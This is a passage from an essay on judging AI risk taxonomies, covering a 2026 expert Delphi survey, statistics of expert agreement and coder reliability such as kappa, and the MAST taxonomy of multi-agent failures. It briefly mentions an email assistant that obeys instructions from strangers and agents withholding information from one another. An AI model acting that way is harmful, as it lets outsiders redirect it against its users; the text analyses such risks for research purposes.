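The clearest failure involved AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could be harmed. All ten kinds of harm on the severity scale concern people, institutions or the environment, so an expert who expected AI systems to suffer could not record that harm. Panellists also interpreted the question differently. One was almost certain there was no risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might far exceed that of all factory farming. Another was more worried about the harm people would do to themselves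 by wrongly treating AI systems as if they had feelings.

The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. But MIT reports that "all 24 risks" had more than a 5% probability of catastrophe even with mitigations, and this total includes AI welfare, for which that probability has no clear meaning.

A risk's rank can depend on how experts are asked about it. As well as rating severity, all 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them. Overreliance, meaning that people trust or depend on AI too much, came eighth on this question but twentieth by severity.

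One reason may be that different people answered the two questions. All the experts could choose overreliance as a top concern, but only the 111 who declared expertise in it rated its severity. Those 111 might have known that the danger was smaller than it looked to the other experts. The researchers suggest this kind of explanation, and also that experts cared about something the severity scale did not capture.

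The scale gives some support to the second explanation. If the company's new recruits gradually lose the ability to write a letter of complaint, nobody is injured, no data leaks and nobody loses rights. The cost may appear under "financial loss", but it would be hard to estimate and harder to attribute to AI. One panellist described overreliance as a slow erosion of judgment that becomes very hard to reverse. The scale measures how much harm occurs by 2030, so it gives no extra weight to harm that will be difficult to undo. To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers could compare the severity ratings and top concerns of the same 111 people.

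The researchers could notice this problem only because overreliance was on the list. A missing risk would have had no rankings to compare.

### Limitations and criticism

The researchers acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. The panellists were specialists in AI risk, with no tested record as forecasters. Broad categories may have hidden differences. For example, "weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a government's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing a chatbot. Harms at the same level of the severity scale may not be equally bad, because permanent authoritarian rule over the world could be far worse than a loss of $100 billion. The experts also did not rate how easy each risk would be to reduce, so the ranking of dangers does not show where money would do the most good.

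The researchers defend the broad categories on practical grounds. Experts already had to rate severity under two scenarios, the vulnerability and responsibility of different groups, and the vulnerability of 14 industries. Splitting the risks further would have multiplied the work, and more experts might have dropped out. This is a good reason to keep the list short, but the researchers could still have asked one open question about what was missing.

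When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the results on an online forum, a reader named Vasco Grilo raised a different criticism. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk rather than only AI. If they would hardly change, Grilo suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, and might only have become associated with them because people are building it into almost everything.

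The survey's wording leaves room for this objection because it asked how likely harm was to occur "from" each risk, not how much more harm there would be than in a world without AI. A panellist had raised nearly the same point during the study, with the example of a medical formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work. Patients may die because the formula keeps them from getting a transplant, but the alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance would not cover. It is unclear whether the harm is the total number of deaths or only the difference in deaths between the two methods.

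The study's definitions partly address Grilo's objection. They describe harms that involve AI, such as using AI to write malicious software, so an expert who followed them closely would not have counted all cybercrime. But an AI-assisted attack could have happened without AI, and the expert would have had to decide whether to count it. The objection affects the comparison between scenarios less, because any harm that would have happened anyway should appear in both and largely cancel out.

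The study is still useful for its purpose, which was to set priorities. Governments may reasonably want to know that specialists put dangerous capabilities and weapons near the top. But the study's questions did not test whether the 24 categories are complete, so it is not evidence that they are.

### Panels that write or revise the list

Other organisers have given their experts more control. *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health* reports two online surveys on AI in public communication about health, held between May and July 2024. In the first, experts answered open questions about opportunities, challenges and risks, among other subjects. The researchers merged similar answers and grouped them into themes. In the second survey, experts chose the three most important items of each kind, and the researchers ranked the items.

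As in a traditional first round, the experts could name any risk they thought of without first reading a list. The weak point is how researchers merge the answers. If one expert wrote that people would stop trusting health advice and another wrote that they would trust a chatbot too much, a researcher could combine both under "trust" and hide the fact that they are opposite dangers. The researchers would stop if no expert objected to the final results, and none did, but the lack of objections is weak evidence that the experts approved.

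*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) describes how a larger panel, initially of 60 international experts, revised a list of pitfalls in how researchers test AI systems for surgery. These are faults in testing rather than harms caused by AI, but the procedure would work equally well for risks. In the first round, the experts confirmed the scope of the project. In the second, they refined the categories, named missing pitfalls and collected supporting references. In the third, they linked the pitfalls to their consequences. In the fourth, 98% agreed with the final catalogue and its categories.

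That 98% is better evidence of completeness than any agreement figure from the 272 experts, because the Delphi panellists had been asked what was missing and could see their suggestions change the list. The organisers also searched the published literature, so the list did not depend entirely on the panel's memory. But the panellists were approving a list they had helped write. Those who had won an argument in the second round had little reason to reopen it in the fourth, and by then everyone had spent three rounds getting used to the same categories.

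Letting experts revise a list also makes their ratings harder to compare. If a panel splits "weapons and cyberattacks" after the first round, its early ratings no longer apply to either part. The 2026 study followed 24 risks through three rounds, which would have been difficult if the categories had changed along the way.

Organisers can avoid this conflict by running two panels. The first answers an open question, sees a draft list, and votes on proposals to add, delete, merge or split categories. The organisers publish every proposal and the reasons for any rejections, so that readers can check whether risks were dropped. The second panel is made up of people who did not help write the list. They name risks before they see it, then rate severity, and can say if the scale does not fit.

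## When agreement among experts is evidence

In the study of surgical AI, 98% of the panel agreed with the final catalogue of pitfalls. If the same share would have agreed with a catalogue that was missing a pitfall, their agreement is no evidence that the final one is complete. The fewer who would have agreed with the incomplete catalogue, the stronger the evidence.

### What one endorsement is worth

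Suppose a designer thinks a taxonomy has a 30% chance of being complete. Suppose also that experts endorse a complete taxonomy 95% of the time and an incomplete one 85% of the time, because they usually overlook the gap. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds of completeness by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so the first endorsement raises the designer's estimate from 30% to about 32%. These endorsement rates are invented, but an experiment that deletes categories from a taxonomy and checks whether experts still endorse it could supply real ones.

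The odds start at 30 to 70. One endorsement barely moves them, but twenty independent endorsements multiply them by about 9.2.

| What the designer learns | Probability that the taxonomy is complete |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 |
| One expert endorses it | 0.32 |
| Twenty endorse it independently | 0.80 |
| Twenty endorse it, but 19 merely repeat the first | 0.32 |
| Nineteen endorse it independently and one refuses | 0.54 |
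| Eighteen endorse it independently and two refuse | 0.26 |

A refusal to endorse a taxonomy is much stronger evidence than an endorsement. Experts refuse to endorse a complete taxonomy 5% of the time and an incomplete one 15% of the time, so each refusal divides the odds that the taxonomy is complete by three and offsets about ten endorsements. If two of twenty experts refuse, the designer should be less confident that the taxonomy is complete than before asking anyone.

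In the EvoRiskBench user study, only 15 of the 20 volunteers said the list of entry points had no obvious gap. If the invented rates applied to them, and the other five all thought something was missing, the probability that the list is complete would fall from 30% to about 1%. But the real rates are unknown, and some of the five may only have found the boundaries unclear.

Unanimous agreement can be a reason to doubt a panel's verdict. If each expert has a 95% chance of endorsing a complete taxonomy, twenty independent experts would all endorse it only 36% of the time, and a hundred only 0.6% of the time. If a panel of a hundred is unanimous, its members may have influenced each other, or the question may have been one that hardly anyone would answer no to.

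### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting large panels comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives a modern version. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, $p$ is greater than ½, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. For an odd number of voters $n$, the probability that the majority is right is

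$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters, $n$, and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101.

Experts who judge completeness may not meet the condition that $p$ exceeds ½. In the example above, an expert who sees an incomplete taxonomy has only a 15% chance of correctly refusing to endorse it. The theorem then works in reverse, and adding experts makes the majority less likely to be right. The majority in a group of three would be right about that taxonomy 6% of the time, and the majority in a group of 11 only 0.3% of the time.

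The number of refusals would still be informative. Among 272 independent experts, about 14 would refuse to endorse a complete taxonomy and about 41 would refuse to endorse an incomplete one. A large majority would approve in both cases, but the refusal counts differ enough to tell the two apart easily. A publisher who reports only that "a large majority approved" leaves out the information needed to do so.

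A secret ballot stops experts from copying each other, but their votes may still not be independent if something else influences them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared language and concepts, and shared surroundings, such as a noisy room, as such influences. The anonymity of a Delphi panel removes none of these. If every panellist learned the subject from the same three frameworks, they could all overlook the same risk even if they never communicated.

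A theorist can restore independence by holding the shared influences fixed, but those influences are often ones that make the experts unreliable. Philosophers call this a tension between independence and competence. Suppose the loss of skills among office workers is missing from all three of those frameworks. Once we know this, learning that one expert overlooked the risk tells us little more about whether the next one will. But we also expect each expert to overlook it, so $p$ is below ½.

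### The effective number of judges

Correlated judgments still carry some information, and there is a simple formula for how much. Suppose $n$ judges make estimates with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ independent judges has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

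$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If the correlation $r$ between experts is 0.2, a panel of 272 gives about as much information as 5 independent judges. If $r$ is 0.05, it gives about as much as 19. These values are only illustrations, since no one has measured the correlation for the experts in the 2026 Delphi study. The effective number of judges can never exceed $1/r$, however large the panel, so the limits here are 5 and 20. Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached the same general conclusion in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

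The formula is for averages, so it applies only roughly to endorsements. It implies that twenty endorsements with $r = 0.2$ are worth about four independent ones. They would raise the designer's 0.30 to about 0.40, rather than the 0.80 that twenty independent ones would give.

Measuring $r$ requires questions with known answers, which researchers have for panels of language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 such items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were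 right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% predicted for independent judges.

Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. People may also be less alike than language models. Kohli's comparison figures on three sets of questions were 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The experiment therefore gives no value of $r$ for AI risk experts, but it shows that nine judges from different organisations can make largely the same mistakes.

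A taxonomy designer could measure $r$, the correlation between experts' errors, by removing items from several lists and asking each expert what is missing. If nearly all the experts miss the same items, the correlation is high, and recruiting more experts of the same kind will hardly help.

Recruiting different experts may help more. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 between AI judges built on the same family of models and at 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, though it still did better than any single member.

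An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be for human experts. Twenty security engineers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges, and adding 80 more raises this only to 2.0. If the panel of twenty instead had five security engineers, five lawyers, five nurses and five union officials, with a correlation of 0.5 within each profession and 0.1 between professions, it would provide as much evidence as 4.4 independent judges.

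### Followers and independent minds

Philosophers have debated how an outsider should treat experts who agree. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The agreement of a thousand such followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even if the guru is usually right.

Goldman's argument uses likelihoods. Let $H$ be the claim that a taxonomy is complete, and let $X$ and $Y$ be endorsements by two experts. Together they multiply the odds of $H$ by

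$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The second fraction measures what $Y$ adds. Suppose a junior engineer follows the head of security's endorsements 80% of the time, whether or not they are correct. The fraction is then 0.80/0.80, or 1, so the engineer's endorsement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". This holds even if the engineer copies only some of the time, as long as the engineer copies mistakes as readily as correct judgments.

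$Y$ adds evidence only if the engineer has some chance of catching an error that the head of security missed. The engineer might catch one by studying a separate set of incidents, or by looking for counterexamples to the head of security's reasons. So an expert who has read the MIT repository can still give useful evidence about it, provided they tried to find a risk that does not fit.

Goldman concludes that a smaller group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. John Pollock suggested that people should assume experts are independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same person. AI risk researchers seem to be a good example, because they cite the same few frameworks.

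*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does seem too strong if followers choose whom to follow. Suppose twenty companies compare the records of rival publishers, then adopt one publisher's taxonomy without checking its categories. Their adoption is some evidence that the publisher is reliable, but little evidence of whether this particular taxonomy has a gap.

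Another dispute concerns whether independence is valuable in itself. In 2020, Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that agreement is more reliable among experts who decide more autonomously. Experts who influence each other agree more often, and Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, shows that Dellsén's result depends on assuming that this extra agreement occurs only when they are wrong.

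Suppose a panel whose members don't confer unanimously endorses 40% of complete taxonomies and 10% of incomplete ones, so its endorsement multiplies the odds of completeness by four. If the members talked to each other, the panel might endorse 40% of complete taxonomies and 20% of incomplete ones, which would lower the multiplier to two. But it could also endorse 60% of complete taxonomies and 10% of incomplete ones, which would raise the multiplier to six. Probability theory alone does not show which of these two effects of discussion is more realistic.

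Wright still values autonomy, but because it lets a group use its members' different knowledge to criticise a claim. Ten identical experts who decide separately are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. On this view, a designer should let a security engineer and a nurse discuss a taxonomy, as long as neither accepts a category just because the other does.

### Miller's three conditions

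In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Miller begins with the reasons experts might agree. They may know something, but they may also have been lucky, share misleading evidence or a bias, or have agreed to present a united front. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists signed a report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. According to the historical account Miller cites, they feared losing authority to physicists and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

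Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

**Experts must agree about the same thing.** They need shared standards of evidence and enough shared meaning to know what they have agreed on, but not the same underlying theory. Two panellists can disagree about whether an AI system really has goals and still file the same cases under "AI pursuing its own goals". AI taxonomies often don't meet even this requirement. As Slattery and colleagues point out, "privacy" can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government spies on its citizens. The 272 experts also rated "dangerous capabilities" separately from "weapons and cyberattacks", although the researchers acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

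**Different kinds of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion.** Researchers also must not ignore or suppress evidence against it. The MIT repository combines 74 frameworks, but these are all documents of one kind, and many rest on reviews of other documents. Combining them with incident records, the results of attacks on real systems and interviews with people whom AI has harmed would make a better case for completeness. OWASP's 2026 list only partly met this condition, because the vote and the incident records disagreed sharply about prompt injection. The organisers were right to publish the conflict, because readers need to know about it.

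**The experts must be socially diverse.** Miller imagines that several kinds of study all find passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies paid for every one. The funding would then explain the agreement better than passive smoking being harmless would. In a real case cited by Goldman, 38% of studies of new cancer drugs with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Security vendors who endorse a list of threats have a similar interest, so a designer should report their answers separately.

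Diversity also protects against biases that nobody has thought of, but people with different biases can still make the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Miller traces this to several unrelated causes: an influential study that seemed to rule out bacteria, a theory that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies' profits from long-term treatment. Similarly, engineers might ignore the loss of workers' skills because it is not a software fault, vendors because they have no product for it, and regulators because no law covers it.

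Miller also criticises Goldman's focus on individuals. Members of a large team can divide the work and rely on each other's results. None would be independent, but together they could cover more than any one could alone. This is a fair defence of trusting the joint result of projects like the MIT repository, but it doesn't justify counting each member's approval as a separate vote.

### Shared ancestry in AI taxonomies

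Much of the apparent agreement between AI taxonomies may exist because they share a source. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* describes the 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues as one of the most widely used. The MIT team adapted it, the Delphi researchers used the MIT team's 24 categories, and the AI Incident Database applies the MIT taxonomy to its records. Finding the same categories in all three is therefore not evidence of independent agreement.

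La Malfa and colleagues, who extended a different taxonomy, had a language model match generated scenarios to the closest existing category, and looked for new themes only among the scenarios left unmatched. This saves work, but a scenario matched to a category it fits badly may never be considered as evidence for a new one.

Taxonomies that inherit categories from one another are much more likely to share an omission. Suppose each of ten taxonomies has a 50% chance of including a certain real risk. If their designers worked independently, the chance that all ten omit it would be 1 in 1,024. If nine copied the tenth, the chance would be 1 in 2. If each of the nine copiers also had a 20% chance of noticing and correcting the omission, the chance would fall to about 7%, which is still about 70 times higher than if all ten had worked independently.

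Counting the entries in a database doesn't show how many experts identified a risk independently. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that the MIT repository lists equivalent concepts from different frameworks as separate entries. Twenty entries about leaked personal data might come from twenty independent discoveries, or from one discovery that nineteen later sources repeated. A low count is just as hard to interpret. Slattery and colleagues found multi-agent risks in only 7% of frameworks. Most experts may think these risks are unimportant, or the frameworks' designers may have started from lists that left them out.

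The same people also appear at several stages. All five members of the core team that ran the Delphi study are co-authors of the MIT taxonomy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists many of the panellists as authors. It also lists Stephen Casper, another co-author of the MIT taxonomy; Rokas Gipiškis, who led the framework with the widest coverage in the repository's April 2025 version; and Simon Mylius, whose earlier work helped shape the severity scale. Recruitment could strengthen these connections, because participants nominated colleagues. Similarly, the MIT team asked people whose frameworks were already in the repository to suggest other frameworks.

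A panel can properly include people who have written about AI risk, because the field is small and the panel would lack expertise without them. But people who have used a set of categories for years will find it hard to notice what the categories leave out, and those who helped write them have a reason not to look for omissions.

A taxonomy based on an earlier one can still improve if its designers look for cases that don't fit and change the categories when they find them. Slattery and colleagues admit that their starting framework created a "lens", but they tried to code risks in the original authors' words, and they changed the framework when risks did not fit.

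### When agreement counts for more

Experts may agree because they have all seen good evidence, so correlated opinions are not always a bad sign. If every engineer who examines the email assistant concludes that it obeys instructions from strangers, it probably does. A taxonomy may also become popular because it works well, in which case people base later taxonomies on it partly for its quality and partly out of habit.

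One way to separate these explanations is to ask people who are unlikely to share the same mistake. If security engineers, insurers, trade unions and patients' groups each produce a list without seeing the others, and "privacy" is on all four, shared training is unlikely to explain the agreement. A risk that appears on only one list also deserves attention, because a complete taxonomy has to include the risks that most people miss.

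The Delphi researchers made a limited comparison of this kind, describing their panel's probabilities of catastrophe as broadly consistent with estimates from forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". That margin is wide enough to include estimates of 20% and 2%. Forecasting tournaments had produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although one of them defined a catastrophe as over 800 million deaths, while the panel's threshold was one million. The researchers also cite evidence that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The comparison therefore provides little support for the exact figures, and it did not test whether a category was missing.

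### Facts, values and words

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a company's customers are exposed to leaks is a question of fact, which more evidence could settle. But who should compensate them depends partly on values. Security engineers have no special authority on that question, so even if a hundred of them agree, their agreement may show only that they share a moral outlook.

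The Delphi researchers regard disagreement about who is vulnerable as largely factual and disagreement about who is responsible as largely about values. For example, whether a company that supplies computing power should answer for the behaviour of interacting AI systems depends partly on how much blame belongs to distant causes. But the survey asked for a single responsibility rating that combined who can deal with a risk, who should, and who contributes to the harm. Two experts could therefore both have rated a company "highly responsible", one because it has the best engineers and the other because it has a moral duty.

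Disagreements about words are easier to resolve. If one manager calls the leak of bank details a privacy failure and another calls it a security failure, the designer can describe the event without using either word and ask both managers what happened and what should change. If they give the same answers, they disagreed only about the label. The test can also expose false agreement. Two managers might both name "privacy" as the company's greatest risk when one wants to encrypt customer records and the other wants the company to stop reading employees' messages.

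All three kinds of question arise when experts judge whether a taxonomy is complete. Suppose a panel is deciding whether a list needs a category for AI welfare. Whether AI systems can suffer is a question of fact, though nobody knows how to settle it. Whether their suffering should count as much as ours is a question of values, and whether to call it an "AI risk" is partly a question of words. If 95% of the panel says the category is unnecessary, the designer still has to ask which of these questions they were answering.

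## Agreement between coders

Experts can endorse a taxonomy without using it, but a coding study requires people to use it. Two or more coders sort the same cases separately, and the researchers compare their answers to test the taxonomy's reliability.

### How kappa works

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases that two coders sort the same way. Its weakness is that coders sometimes agree by luck. Two people who toss coins to decide whether each case is misuse will agree about half the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa:

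$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each coder assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance, and kappa is the share of it that the coders achieved. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

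Suppose two employees at the company with the email assistant each sort the same 100 incident reports into "misuse" and "not misuse". The table shows two ways they could agree on 90 of the reports.

| | Both say misuse | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse is common | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Misuse is rare | 2 | 5 | 5 | 88 | 90% | 0.23 |

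In the first row, each employee calls half the reports misuse. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, so kappa is $(0.9 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.80$. In the second row, each employee calls only seven of the 100 reports misuse. Because both say "not misuse" 93% of the time, they would often agree by chance, and $p_e$ rises to $0.93^2 + 0.07^2$, or about 0.87. Kappa is then $(0.9 - 0.87)/(1 - 0.87)$, or about 0.23.

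Cohen's kappa compares two coders. For three or more, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which is based on the average agreement across all pairs and does not require the same people to code every case. Averaging Cohen's kappa over the pairs instead may make little difference in practice. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how AI agents coordinate, four experts reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.398 on one question, and the Cohen's averages over the six pairs closely matched the Fleiss figures.

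Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated when some answers are missing, and it can count some disagreements as worse than others. On a severity scale, for example, two coders who answer "severe" and "catastrophic" disagree less than two who answer "negligible" and "catastrophic".

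### Why high agreement can give a low kappa

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called this drop in kappa a paradox in 1990, and people still disagree about whether it is a fault. The drop can be defended because the second row of the table describes a real problem. The employees agreed on only two of the 12 reports that at least one of them called misuse. The 90% figure doesn't show this disagreement, which should matter to anyone who plans to act on the "misuse" label.

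Kappa also depends on the mix of cases, even when the coders' skill stays the same. Suppose two coders each have a 95% chance of labeling any report correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If half the reports are misuse, their kappa will be about 0.81. If only 5% are, it will be about 0.45. Two studies with different mixes of cases can therefore report very different kappas for equally clear definitions.

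In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had two AI models label chatbot conversations in which something went wrong, often without any complaint from the user. For "the drift", in which a conversation loses its connection to what the user wanted, the models agreed 94% of the time, but kappa was only 0.32. A stray label, "the visible", had 100% agreement after rounding and a kappa of 0.00. This happens when one coder uses a label once or twice and the other never does, because observed agreement ($p_o$) then equals the agreement expected by chance ($p_e$).

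Reporting the full table of answers avoids the problem. Readers can use the four counts (88, 5, 5 and 2) to see how often the coders agreed and how rare the category was, and to calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

### Labels for kappa

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. The most popular scale, which Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, runs from "slight" to "almost perfect" in steps of 0.2. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Mary McHugh proposed a stricter scale in 2012, and the organisers of the field trials for DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, used a more generous one.

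| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh | DSM-5 field trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | Fair | Minimal | Questionable |
| 0.45 | Moderate | Weak | Good |
| 0.66 | Substantial | Moderate | Very good |

No scale of this kind suits every purpose. A kappa of 0.66 may be enough for a rough comparison of two large groups of incidents, but a company that fines a supplier whenever a report is classified as "misuse" needs higher agreement. The labels also don't account for how common each category is, so the same two coders, with 95% accuracy, can have "almost perfect" agreement on one set of reports and "moderate" agreement on another.

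### The MAST taxonomy of multi-agent failures

MAST is a taxonomy of how teams of AI agents fail, and its kappa of 0.88 is the main evidence for its clarity. Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They collected more than 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did, from five systems, including ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. Expert annotators read the traces without a prepared list of failures, named the ones they saw, and continued until new traces seemed to add nothing. Each spent more than 20 hours doing this. They identified 14 failure modes, such as repeating a finished step or withholding information that another agent needs.

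Three annotators then tested the taxonomy in three rounds, using five different traces in each. In the first round, kappa was only 0.24. The annotators discussed their disagreements and added, deleted, split, merged and redefined failure modes until they agreed about all five traces. Kappa was 0.92 in the second round and 0.84 in the third.

Using new traces in each round was good practice, because otherwise the annotators would have been tested on cases they had already settled. Cemri and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.88 for all 15 traces, but that figure equals the average of the last two rounds. The average of all three is 0.67. The low first score shows how unclear the categories were, even to people who had spent days building them, but it is not a reason to distrust the final taxonomy, since they rewrote it afterwards.

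The samples were also small. Checking five traces for 14 failure modes takes 70 yes-or-no decisions per annotator. If a quarter of the answers are "yes", each extra disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.04, so three more would lower it from 0.88 to 0.77.

Cemri and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o1 model as an automated annotator. Its kappa against the human labels from the third round was 0.58 when they gave it only the definitions and 0.77 when they added examples. With examples, it found 77% of the failures that people had marked. It then labelled the rest of a collection of over 200 traces, so MAST's published figures for how common each failure is depend heavily on the model's labels. The researchers also tried the taxonomy on two systems and two sets of tasks that they had not used to build it. Kappa was 0.79, which is good evidence that the definitions still make sense outside the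 original systems.

Agreement between annotators does not show that MAST is complete, and Cemri and colleagues don't claim that it covers every failure. While revising the taxonomy, they removed failures of efficiency to keep it focused on whether agents complete their tasks correctly. MAST therefore has no category for what happened in one trace, where two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs from a playlist, one at a time, when a single request would have fetched them all. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents that adjusted their estimates towards a midpoint to reach a consensus, a case that did not fit cleanly into any one MAST category.

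Cemri and colleagues also used MAST to improve ChatDev. Giving its agents clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and separately adding a check on whether the finished program met the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. They kept the underlying model and the tasks the same, so the design changes probably caused the improvement. It is less clear how much the taxonomy helped, because nobody tried to improve ChatDev without it. A developer who watched the system approve a chess program that allowed illegal moves might well have added the same check.

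### Why kappas from 2026 differ so much

Later studies of AI failures report agreement between coders ranging from 0.23 to 0.85. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failures of agents doing scientific research into 45 patterns. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 12 failure modes for agents attempting varied, difficult tasks. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduced MAST to four broader categories and applied them to agents that had failed at web tasks. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to label failures in text games, simulated households, shopping and travel planning.

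| Study | Coders | Cases | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Three people, after revising the taxonomy together | 10 (last two rounds) | 0.88 |
| Fei and colleagues | Three people, in the fifth round of revision | 50 | 0.85 |
| Shi and colleagues | Two people working independently | 200 | 0.66, pooled over 12 categories |
| Luan and colleagues | Three people working independently | 536 | 0.37 to 0.72, by category |
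| Huang and colleagues | Two AI models | 1,821 | 0.23 to 0.64, by type of task |

This table is a poor basis for ranking the taxonomies because the studies used different cases and different numbers of categories, and their coders had prepared in different ways. The two highest figures both come from coders who had discussed their disagreements and changed the taxonomy until they agreed.

Discussion can raise kappa by improving the definitions, which helps everyone who uses them. For example, the coders may discover that "repetition" is vague and define it better. But discussion can also raise kappa through shared understandings that the coders never write down. They may have decided to count a second attempt as repetition only if nothing had changed in between, and a new user who reads the definition won't know this. In Fei and colleagues' study, the experts may also have remembered particular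 cases, if they relabelled the same 50 records in every round.

Coders can also raise kappa by deleting or merging the categories they find hardest. This makes the taxonomy easier to apply, but a deleted category may have been an important one. For example, if the company's coders can't agree about which employees are losing their skills, they can raise kappa by deleting that category, but the taxonomy will no longer cover skill loss.

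Giving a written taxonomy to people who took no part in the coders' discussions shows how much of the agreement comes from the text. Suppose a panel of three reaches a kappa of 0.9 after discussion, having decided that a leak of bank details is "misuse". A second panel starts from the same text and also reaches 0.9, but decides that the leak is "privacy". A company that hires one coder from each panel will get inconsistent records. The useful figure is therefore the agreement between the panels, which will usually be lower than the agreement within them.

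Luan and colleagues' study comes fairly close to such a test, because their annotators applied categories that another team had devised. All of them first practised on examples with known answers. Their weakest category was "repeated or stalled progress", with a kappa of 0.374. It combines two MAST failure modes, one of which, step repetition, was the most common failure in the original study. The annotators had trouble deciding when a reasonable second attempt becomes a pointless one. This kappa isn't directly comparable with MAST's 0.88, because Luan and colleagues had merged categories and used different systems. Still, a reader who knew only the 0.88 would not have expected agreement this low on a category drawn from MAST.

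The choice of cases matters as well. Each scenario that EvoRiskBench's volunteers sorted had an intended category, and real incidents are usually messier.

### Pooled figures

Researchers often combine all the categories into a single kappa. This can hide a category that coders can't apply, and the combined kappa can look better than the kappa for any single category.

Suppose two coders check 100 reports for unreliable output and for bias. Each coder says "yes" to unreliable output for 90 reports and "yes" to bias for 10, but chooses the reports at random. For each risk, we should expect them to agree on about 82 reports. That is exactly what chance predicts, so both kappas are 0. If the researchers pool the 200 decisions, half of each coder's answers are "yes", and $p_e$ falls to 0.5:

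$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.64$$

Both coders think unreliable output is common and bias is rare, but they don't agree on which reports contain either. Landis and Koch would still call their level of agreement "substantial".

The gap is smaller in real studies, but it can still be wide. Potts and Sudhof's pooled kappa was 0.81, while the average over their categories was 0.60. Part of the difference comes from including the stray label, which had a kappa of zero. Without it, the average is 0.67.

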